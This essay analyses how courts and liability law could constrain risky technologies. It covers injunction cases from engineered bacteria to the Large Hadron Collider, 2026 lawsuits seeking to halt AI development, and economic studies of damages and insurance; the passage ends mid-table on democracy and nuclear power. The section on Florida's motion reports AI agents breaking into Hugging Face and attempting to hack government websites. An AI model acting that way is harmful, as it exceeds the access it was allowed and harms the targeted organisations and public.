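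### What a plaintiff must show

In a US federal court, a plaintiff first needs standing. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court order would remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm.

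A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction, an order issued before trial, must also pass a four-part test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and whales. She must show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order would serve the public interest. Lower courts had sometimes accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court said was too lenient.

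Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, which would be reason enough to stop most experiments. But the harm is not likely, and the plaintiff's own death is even less likely. If nobody has run such an experiment before, she also has no past accidents to cite, and the defendant's experts will call her 1 in 10,000 estimate a guess.

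Judges could weigh such risks differently. In 1986 the federal appeals judge Richard Posner proposed granting a preliminary injunction when

*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d,

where *P* is the plaintiff's chance of winning the case, *H*ₚ is the irreparable harm to her if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and *H*_d is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. A plaintiff with a 25% chance of winning would get her injunction if her harm were more than three times the defendant's. If a judge counted expected deaths as harm, even a small chance of an enormous disaster could outweigh a certain loss of profit. *Winter* leaves little room for this, because irreparable harm has to be likely however large it would be.

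### How a lawsuit held up an engineered bacterium

In 1983 two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, planned to spray a potato field with bacteria from which they had deleted a gene. The ordinary bacteria help frost form on leaves, and the scientists hoped the altered ones would protect crops. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved the test. The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued with several allies.

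The plaintiffs in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions in advance. They therefore had to show only that the NIH had not studied the danger properly, not that the bacteria were dangerous. The NIH had dealt with the possible spread of the bacteria in little more than a sentence. In May 1984 Judge John Sirica barred the university from going ahead and barred the NIH from approving any other outdoor release. In February 1985 a federal appeals court lifted the general ban on approvals but kept the hold on the Berkeley test.

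The lawsuit constrained the university, which had been ready to spray in 1983. But the court could stop the experiment only by suspending the federal approval. The NIH's rules bound only institutions that received its funding, so a company without that funding could have sprayed without asking, and there would have been no federal approval for a judge to suspend under NEPA. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company with a similar product, voluntarily asked the NIH for approval.

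The EPA then closed most of this gap by treating the bacteria as a pesticide, which needs a permit no matter who pays for the research. When the EPA learned that the company had injected the bacteria into trees on its Oakland roof without permission, it fined the company and suspended its permit. The company sprayed a strawberry field in April 1987, and the Berkeley team sprayed its potatoes a few days later. The injunction accounts for only part of the nearly four-year delay, because the EPA's review and local opposition also contributed.

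### Monsanto's alfalfa

*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) made this kind of injunction harder to get. In 2005 the Department of Agriculture stopped regulating alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup, without first preparing a full environmental impact statement. Bees carry alfalfa pollen between fields, and growers of conventional alfalfa sued because the engineered genes might spread to their crops. In 2007 a federal judge in California cancelled the department's decision and prohibited nearly all new planting until the department finished the statement. He let farmers keep the roughly 220,000 acres they had already planted.

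The Supreme Court threw out the prohibition on planting by seven votes to one. The majority held that courts can't assume an injunction is the right response to a NEPA violation, and that the growers had to pass the usual four-part test. Cancelling the department's decision had already made new planting illegal, and the growers hadn't shown that they needed an injunction as well.

Monsanto won this case but still could not sell its seed until January 2011, when the department completed its study and deregulated the crop again. The growers had also established standing because the risk of contamination was already forcing them to pay for tests on their crops, but people who fear an unprecedented disaster can rarely show such expenses.

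NEPA is now less useful to plaintiffs. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on how much environmental review to do. AI models don't need federal approval, so plaintiffs have none to challenge.

### The case against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared that it could create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists who reviewed the danger for CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider, pointed out that cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

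The American courts dismissed the case without deciding who was right about the physics. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, the district judge ruled that the United States' contribution to the collider was not a "major federal action" under NEPA, because the country had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project. By then CERN had already sent its first beams around the ring. In 2010 an appeals court affirmed the dismissal on the ground that Wagner lacked standing. It held that his fear was speculative and that, in any case, the injury he alleged, "destruction of the earth", would not result from the US government's failure to write an environmental impact statement.

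The outcome was surely right, but only because the physicists were right. The courts relied on reasons about funding and control, and could have rejected a well-founded warning just as easily on the same grounds. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson argued that judges who can't assess the physics can still ask whether the people vouching for an experiment have done careful work and have something to gain from the answer. Judges could ask the same about a company's assessment of its own AI model.

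### A landfill and an eggplant

Even when there is no federal approval to suspend, a court can stop a private company from creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as clean air. *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) concerned a hazardous-waste landfill that the company had opened above an old coal mine in Illinois, with state permits. The village argued that the ground would sink, releasing the chemicals and perhaps setting off an explosion. None of this had happened yet, but the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste because it found serious injury highly probable.

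One of the judges, Howard Ryan, agreed with the result but wrote that a lower probability of harm than the majority required should be enough when the possible harm is severe. His view would help anyone trying to stop an unlikely catastrophe, but it was not the court's holding. The village also had ordinary evidence about sinking ground and leaking drums, which experts could examine.

Philippine law comes close to Ryan's view. The constitution recognises a right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". Under court rules adopted in 2010, organisations can enforce this right against private bodies as well as officials through a special order, the writ of *kalikasan* (nature). If the science is uncertain, judges must give the right the benefit of the doubt, so in effect a developer has to show that its product is safe.

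Greenpeace and a farmers' group used the writ against field trials of Bt eggplant, a crop engineered to make a protein that kills insects. The Court of Appeals ordered a permanent halt in 2013, and the Supreme Court upheld it in December 2015. Seven months later it reversed itself because the dispute was moot, since the trials had finished in 2012, before either court ruled.

The next ruling came early enough to affect deployment. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permits for growing Bt eggplant and Golden Rice commercially. Scientists had engineered the rice to reduce vitamin A deficiency, and farmers were already growing it. Under the American test, opponents would have had to show that the crops were likely to cause irreparable harm, and they would probably have failed.

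### Florida's request to stop OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in June 2026. His complaint had ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and violations of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The complaint mostly concerned harm to ChatGPT's users, particularly children.

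On 28 September Uthmeier asked for much more, filing a motion for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The injunction would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and bar the company from misrepresenting the product's safety. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that Bloomberg Law described the request as a form of prior authorisation for new models.

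Uthmeier has two advantages over Wagner and Sancho. The trade practices act authorises him to seek injunctions on the state's behalf, so he doesn't have to show that he was injured himself. He can also cite recent incidents. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) lists several from the motion, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attempts to hack US government websites. Uthmeier even claims that OpenAI supports the motion ("They have asked the government to tie them to the mast"), because Altman has called for the industry to slow down.

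The request to halt development is still by far the weakest part of the motion. Judges normally tailor an injunction to the violation. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge can order it to stop misleading them, but that violation doesn't justify stopping it from training the next model. Public nuisance is a better basis, as in Wilsonville, though Florida would have to show that a model that doesn't exist yet is likely to harm Floridians. OpenAI also trains its models outside Florida. A court can order a company to change its conduct elsewhere, but a county judge may hesitate to set national AI policy.

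OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI had announced the pause three days before Uthmeier filed the motion, so the motion did not cause the pause. A promise to stop doesn't usually end a case if the defendant remains free to start again, but it could persuade a judge that there is no emergency.

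OpenAI's arguments in separate damages suits suggest how it may fight the rest of Florida's case. It told a federal court that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

The only significant ruling so far in Florida's own case was about which court should hear it. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Court records showed the motion for an injunction still pending in mid-November (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). Seven weeks without a decision would be a long time if the case really were an emergency.

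### Other requests to freeze development

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Besides financial penalties, the states want a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI would find that hard to prove because researchers have no agreed test for alignment.

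On 12 November, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). They base the claim on California's unfair competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful and unfair business practices.

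Since 2004 private plaintiffs have needed to show that they lost money or property to sue under that law. Hayes's *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI* reports that the groups say they had to move staff and money from other projects to deal with the dangers of AI. That claim would probably fail in federal court, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". But California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* in 2023, so the nonprofits have a real chance of getting a hearing.

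Winning the injunction will be much harder:

- The companies will probably argue that the nonprofits want a judge to overrule the state's elected officials. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have allowed court orders against dangerous models, and signed SB 53 instead.
- A judge would need a way to decide whether one model is "more capable" than another. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at writing code.
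- The order would bind five companies and leave their competitors, including those in China, free to continue.
- California courts generally require a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post security for the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. For five of the world's most valuable AI developers, a judge could set a sum that no charity can pay.

The nonprofits can answer part of this with the companies' own statements. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the complaint cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of a disastrous outcome at 25%. Wagner had no such admission from CERN. A judge might still regard the estimate as speculation, and 25% is below the usual meaning of "likely".

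Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that a class action in June 2023 asked a federal court to freeze both access to OpenAI's products and their development until the company met certain conditions, including an independent council to approve the products' uses. The lawsuit did not result in a freeze.

### When the company is the plaintiff

Developers also use injunctions to block laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 27 July 2026 over a Minnesota law that bans "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. The law carries penalties of up to $500,000. According to xAI, a platform can be liable even if it neither knew about nor intended the image.

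xAI ran into the same obstacles as the people who sue AI companies. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that the judge refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July, the day before the law took effect. The company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, citing the delay and the absence of irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

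The Justice Department had filed a statement in the case. The department took no position on the injunction, but it argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Constantin (2026), in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, describes the filing as support for the company.

The department gave xAI stronger support in Colorado. The state's AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the act restricted speech, and the department joined the case on the company's side. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law. The suit was not the only reason for the change, since legislators had been trying to weaken the act long before it was filed and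 had already postponed the act once.

In a third case, the department tried to stop others from suing. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 for running dozens of gas turbines without air permits in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data centre across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP wants daily fines of about $124,000 and an injunction to stop the turbines until xAI has permits. xAI has said that temporary turbines don't need permits.

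Courts are used to this kind of case. The turbines stand near homes and schools, and the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. But the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the data centre is critical to national security and that enforcing federal law is the executive's job. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School, quoted in Paddison's *Trump’s Justice Department urges court to throw out pollution lawsuit*, said that the department was not disputing the allegations but making "a very unusual claim that citizen suits are unconstitutional". If courts accepted that claim, residents near a polluting plant would depend on the government to sue, and in this case the government has sided with the company.

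### Is an AI model speech?

The First Amendment limits what American legislatures and judges can forbid people to say. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, orders that prevent speech in advance. If a model's output is speech, an injunction against releasing the model could be a prior restraint, and a plaintiff would then need far stronger evidence than *Winter* requires.

Even then, a court can sometimes block publication. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He feared that wrongly refusing the injunction could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed much the same information. An injunction against releasing a model's weights would face the same problem, because nobody can recall the weights once copies are circulating.

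Courts have barely begun to decide whether AI output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the suicide of a boy who had been talking to a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since raised a free-speech defence in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and that a victim's widow has asked the court to reject it.

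The argument is stronger against some restrictions than others. Minnesota bans a tool because of what its pictures show, so xAI can claim that the state is regulating content. Florida's objection to ChatGPT's use of first-person language also concerns words. An order not to train a model without outside safety checks applies regardless of the model's later output, and a court could treat it more like a building permit requirement. OpenAI would probably answer that stopping a model's development prevents all of that output. Minnesota's case might give an appeals court its first chance to consider these questions, but the judges could uphold the decision simply because xAI sued too late.

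## Does the prospect of damages make developers more careful?

Most people who sue over a dangerous product want money for an injury that has already happened, and an injunction would come too late to help them. Still, a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful beforehand. The strength of that reason depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes the harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

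The economist Steven Shavell did much of the work on when the threat of damages is enough to make companies careful. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but they might cause more harm than they could pay for, which favours regulation. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that combining the two generally works best.

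### A precaution worth taking that the firm skips

Suppose an AI developer can spend $0.6 billion on a precaution that removes a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society gains $0.4 billion if the developer takes the precaution.

The developer's own calculation is different. It is worth $500 billion, so it cannot lose more than that, and it thinks a court would hold it liable only half the time, because victims might be unable to prove what caused the disaster. Its expected damages without the precaution are

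0.001 × 0.5 × $500 billion = $0.25 billion.

The developer therefore saves $0.35 billion by skipping the precaution.

Solving only one of these problems would not change the developer's decision. Its expected damages would rise to $0.5 billion if courts always held it liable, or if it had unlimited assets but still escaped liability half the time. In both cases, the precaution would cost more than that.

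Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that judgment-proof companies take too little care and engage in too many dangerous activities. He also found that negligence can work better than strict liability against them. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, and courts never make mistakes. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer $0.5 billion in expected damages, which is still less than its $0.6 billion cost. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens, so the precaution saves the full 0.2% of $500 billion, or $1 billion, and the developer takes it. But this requires judges to know which precautions a developer should have taken, and with a new technology they may not.

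### What happened when aircraft makers stopped being liable

Starting in the 1970s, American makers of small aircraft faced a growing number of lawsuits, some over planes they had built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress ended their liability for accidents involving planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the age limit to study the law's effect on accidents. It followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes above and below the limit, before and after 1994, adjusting for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture. Ending the makers' liability reduced a plane's chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74% a year. Planes that reached the age limit after 1994 showed almost the same drop. When Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987,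 the drop disappeared, as expected if the law had caused it.

A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a drop of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant. The main effect was 13.6% in the version published in 2012, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, a 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post by Tabarrok.

Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. They retired old planes sooner, flew less at night, filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often.

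This finding supports the basic theory that people take more care when they bear the cost of an accident. But it can't show whether liability makes manufacturers build safer planes, because they had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier. It is also a poor guide to harm from AI, since bystanders, such as patients whose hospital shuts down in an AI-assisted cyberattack, can't avoid the harm the way pilots can by cancelling a flight.

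### Did more lawsuits make products safer?

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reviewed what happened to three widely sold products while lawsuits against their manufacturers increased.

| Product | Evidence on liability | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before |
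| Cars | A regression covered the growth in liability between 1950 and 1988 | It found no detectable effect on deaths |
| Vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

Polinsky and Shavell think the case for holding manufacturers liable to their customers is weak for many widely sold products. Liability adds little to safety, they argue, because customers avoid dangerous goods and regulators already set safety standards. It is also expensive, since the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for each dollar that reaches a victim.

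In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, the legal scholars Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that this evidence was "surprisingly scant" and that few areas of law could survive a demand for statistical proof of their benefits. They also thought Polinsky and Shavell trusted markets and regulators too much and ignored the principle that a person wrongfully injured by a product should be able to hold its maker accountable.

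The evidence is too weak to show that liability has no effect. Most of it tracks an industry over time without comparing it to a similar industry that faced no such lawsuits. Many car crashes have nothing to do with a defect, so a modest improvement in design might not show up in crash totals. Vaccine makers may have had no safer vaccine ready to sell. In five case studies of vehicle safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, the policy researcher John Graham found that liability was never necessary for an improvement but may sometimes have been sufficient, or have made the improvement happen sooner.

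American anaesthetists provide a more encouraging example. In the mid-1980s they paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. Their professional society began studying past claims to learn what had gone wrong, and in 1986 it adopted standards for monitoring patients during surgery. Deaths from anaesthesia fell sharply, although better monitoring equipment was also becoming available.

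Polinsky and Shavell see a stronger case for liability to strangers than to customers, because strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, can't punish a company by refusing to buy its product. Many victims of an AI catastrophe would be in the same position, so even these critics' reasoning supports liability to them.

### When liability drives suppliers away

Large damages can also stop companies from selling useful products. Vitek, a leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay. Makers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. In response, many suppliers refused to sell materials to makers of any kind of implant.

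Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which had prompted lawsuits, to measure the effect on other implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies' patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials abroad. Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from most liability in 1998, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

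Liability clearly restrained implant makers, but it affected implants in general, not just the dangerous ones. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They did not subtract the value of any injuries avoided, so the study cannot show whether the public gained or lost overall.

Liability doesn't always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo found in an earlier study that medical device patenting fell after states reduced doctors' malpractice liability, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. In a later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, they found that lawsuits led companies to introduce fewer new products in the same device category but did not reduce patenting.

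Galasso and Luo expect that what happened with implants could also happen with AI and robotics. If a start-up builds a medical chatbot on a large developer's model and goes bankrupt after an accident, the victims will probably sue the large developer. That developer could respond by making its model safer or by refusing to serve medical start-ups.

A company can also shift a risky activity to another company with fewer assets. In 1990, as Congress prepared to remove most dollar limits on liability for oil spills, Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in their own ships. If shipping companies with fewer assets carried the oil instead, a spill would do as much damage, but victims could recover less money.

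### The deaths and violence cases against OpenAI

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several of the lawsuits filed against OpenAI over suicides and violent crimes. Matt and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Another suit concerns a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself, and others concern the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In North Carolina, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, though prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

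The campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits with other lawyers in October, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. It expects the suits to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, where one court handles many similar claims against OpenAI.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In the Raine case it blamed the boy's "misuse" of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida shooting. It denied that ChatGPT is a product and argued that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, Field reported.

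The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product affects what victims have to prove. Product liability law looks mainly at whether the product was defective, as Goldberg and Zipursky explain, while negligence law looks at how the company behaved. If OpenAI successfully argues that ChatGPT is not a product, victims will probably have to show that the company was careless. That may be possible, because OpenAI knows that vulnerable people use ChatGPT. Its data from 2025 indicated that, in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

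Courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for someone else's deliberate crime, but may do so if the crime was foreseeable and the company could reasonably have prevented it. A crime is much more foreseeable when a chatbot helps a user who has just announced a plan to kill than when it gives a stranger a gun shop's opening hours.

None of these cases against OpenAI had produced a publicly known verdict or settlement by mid-October 2026. The closest ruling came in the *Garcia* case against Character.AI, where a federal judge in May 2025 let the mother's product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

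Both companies changed their products after families sued. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines filed their case, and parents can now receive alerts if a child discusses self-harm. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November. The companies also faced bad publicity and pressure from politicians, so it's hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed. They probably had some effect, since each suit made private conversations public and threatened the company with damages.

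### Two verdicts against social-media companies

Social-media companies have already faced juries on similar claims. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and Google said it would appeal the one in Los Angeles.

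The Los Angeles plaintiff sued over features such as endless scrolling rather than particular posts, because federal law shields platforms from most claims over what their users publish. Her success suggests that juries will hold companies responsible for how they design software, which increases the legal risk for OpenAI.

The amounts are small for companies of this size. Meta takes in $375 million in less than a day. But thousands of similar claims are pending, and a thousand awards of $6 million would come to $6 billion. Damages are best at deterring this kind of harm because it happens often, the victims are alive or have families who can sue, and the company can pay.

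### Making near misses expensive

After a catastrophe, there might be nobody able to pay damages, or nobody left to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, to account for the larger risk the developer took. He also wants strict liability for harm from dangerous AI systems, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

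Suppose the developer's $0.6 billion precaution would also remove a 10% chance of a smaller accident that causes $50 million in damage. The developer still expects to escape liability half the time, so each dollar of damages for the smaller accident costs it five cents in advance. It already expects to lose $0.25 billion from the catastrophe. To raise its expected loss to the full $1 billion, a court would have to award about

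$0.75 billion ÷ 0.05 = $15 billion

after the smaller accident. The developer could pay this, and the prospect would make the precaution worthwhile.

But $15 billion is 300 times the $50 million in damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Nine times $50 million is $450 million, which would raise the developer's expected loss only to about $0.28 billion. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case, and Weil's award would punish the developer largely for danger to such people.

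Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, so Weil's plan would need a change in state law even if the constitutional problem were solved. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Developers would have more reason to conceal accidents, which would make the duty to report them more important. The plan also does nothing about a catastrophe that happens without a smaller accident first.

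### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause, as many governments do with drivers. An insurer that can check safety measures will charge careful developers less, which gives developers a reason to be careful.

Insurance would solve only part of the problem in the example. If the developer had to buy cover for the full $1 trillion, the insurer would expect to pay in half the cases where the harm occurred. Its fair premium for this risk would therefore be $0.5 billion without the precaution and nothing with it. The precaution costs $0.6 billion, so the developer would still not take it. If strict liability made payment certain whenever the harm occurred, the precaution would cut the premium by $1 billion and the developer would take it.

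If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, insurance weakens the developer's reason to take it. The premium stays the same either way, and the insurer pays for the catastrophe, so the developer saves nothing by being careful. Without insurance, it would at least have its own $500 billion at stake. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant and then neglects to train its workers, because the insurer won't notice. His *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) adds that such requirements may keep out companies that have few assets but whose work is worth the risk.

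Insurers would struggle to judge the safety of a frontier model, since researchers still disagree about how to assess it. They also couldn't cover a $1 trillion loss, which is more than the combined capital of the world's reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers). A smaller compulsory policy could still be useful if it gave outside inspectors access to the developer, but most of the catastrophic risk would remain uninsured.

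### How Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but the companies feared the cost of an accident. Insurers offered about $60 million of cover per reactor, while a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million and the government the rest.

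Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Each operator must now buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others run their plants safely. In exchange for the cap on liability, victims of a serious accident don't have to prove negligence.

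The Cato Institute (2002) called Price-Anderson an implicit subsidy because the industry does not pay for the risk above the cap. The act also protects the companies that make reactor parts, so a manufacturer whose faulty design caused an accident would owe the public nothing. This weakens the incentive that damages would otherwise give these companies to be careful, and regulators bear the main burden of keeping reactors safe.

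In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the federal cap on liability for nuclear accidents in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*, accepting a lower court's finding that the disputed plants would probably not be built without the cap. If that finding was right, the prospect of damages was restraining private companies before any accident had happened, and Congress removed the restraint because it wanted nuclear power.

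The companies' reluctance also shows that the simple calculation for the AI developer is incomplete. A company that cared only about its average profit might have built the plants and relied on bankruptcy to escape the worst losses. But large manufacturers such as General Electric had profitable businesses in other fields and weren't willing to risk them on a reactor. A rich AI developer might be similarly cautious, unless it believes that a competitor will take the risk anyway.

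## Are democracies slower than autocracies to adopt nuclear power?

More than 30 countries have built nuclear power plants since the 1950s, under every kind of government, so researchers can compare democracies with autocracies statistically, which they can do for few other risky technologies. This comparison is needed because one country's cap on nuclear liability can't show how democracies generally treat nuclear power.

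Some researchers find that less democratic countries are more likely to start building reactors, while others find no difference. Much of the disagreement arises because they include different countries and define adoption differently.

### How to read these studies

Most of the researchers start with a table that has one row for each country in each year. The row for Spain in 1964, for example, would record that Spain was a dictatorship and that it began building its first sizeable reactor that year. It would also include controls, which are other things that might have affected the decision, such as the size of the economy, demand for electricity, dependence on imported fuel and any pursuit of nuclear weapons. A regression then estimates how the chance of starting a reactor differs between more and less democratic countries that are alike in these respects. Without controls, the regression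 could mistake an effect of wealth for an effect of democracy, because rich countries can more easily afford reactors and also tend to be democratic.

Researchers usually measure regime type, meaning where a state stands between democracy and autocracy, with an index. The Polity index runs from −10 for a full autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates countries on political rights and civil liberties.

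*Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) used 3,651 rows of data in its main test of democracy, but only about 30 countries connected a first sizeable reactor to the grid in the period studied. A handful of countries can therefore change the result, so the evidence may be weaker than the number of rows suggests.

### What four studies found

*Democratic quality and nuclear power* (Neumann, Sorge and colleagues, 2020) is the widest comparison of countries. *Challenges in nuclear energy adoption* (Kim, Yasmine and colleagues, 2023) covers countries that gave up or postponed their nuclear plans. *Democracy, economic development and low carbon energy* (Clulow and Reiner, 2023) is about nuclear power's share of each country's electricity.

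| Study | Countries and years | Outcome | Link with democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann and colleagues | 166, 1960–2017 | Introducing nuclear power | Less democratic countries are more likely to introduce it |
| Brutschin and colleagues | 79, 1950–2018 | Connecting a first sizeable reactor to the grid | None detected |
| Kim and colleagues | 51 with no working plant by 2020, 1960–2020 | Halting a programme, and leaving it halted | None for halting; democracies are more likely to leave it halted, but not in comparisons of each country with itself |
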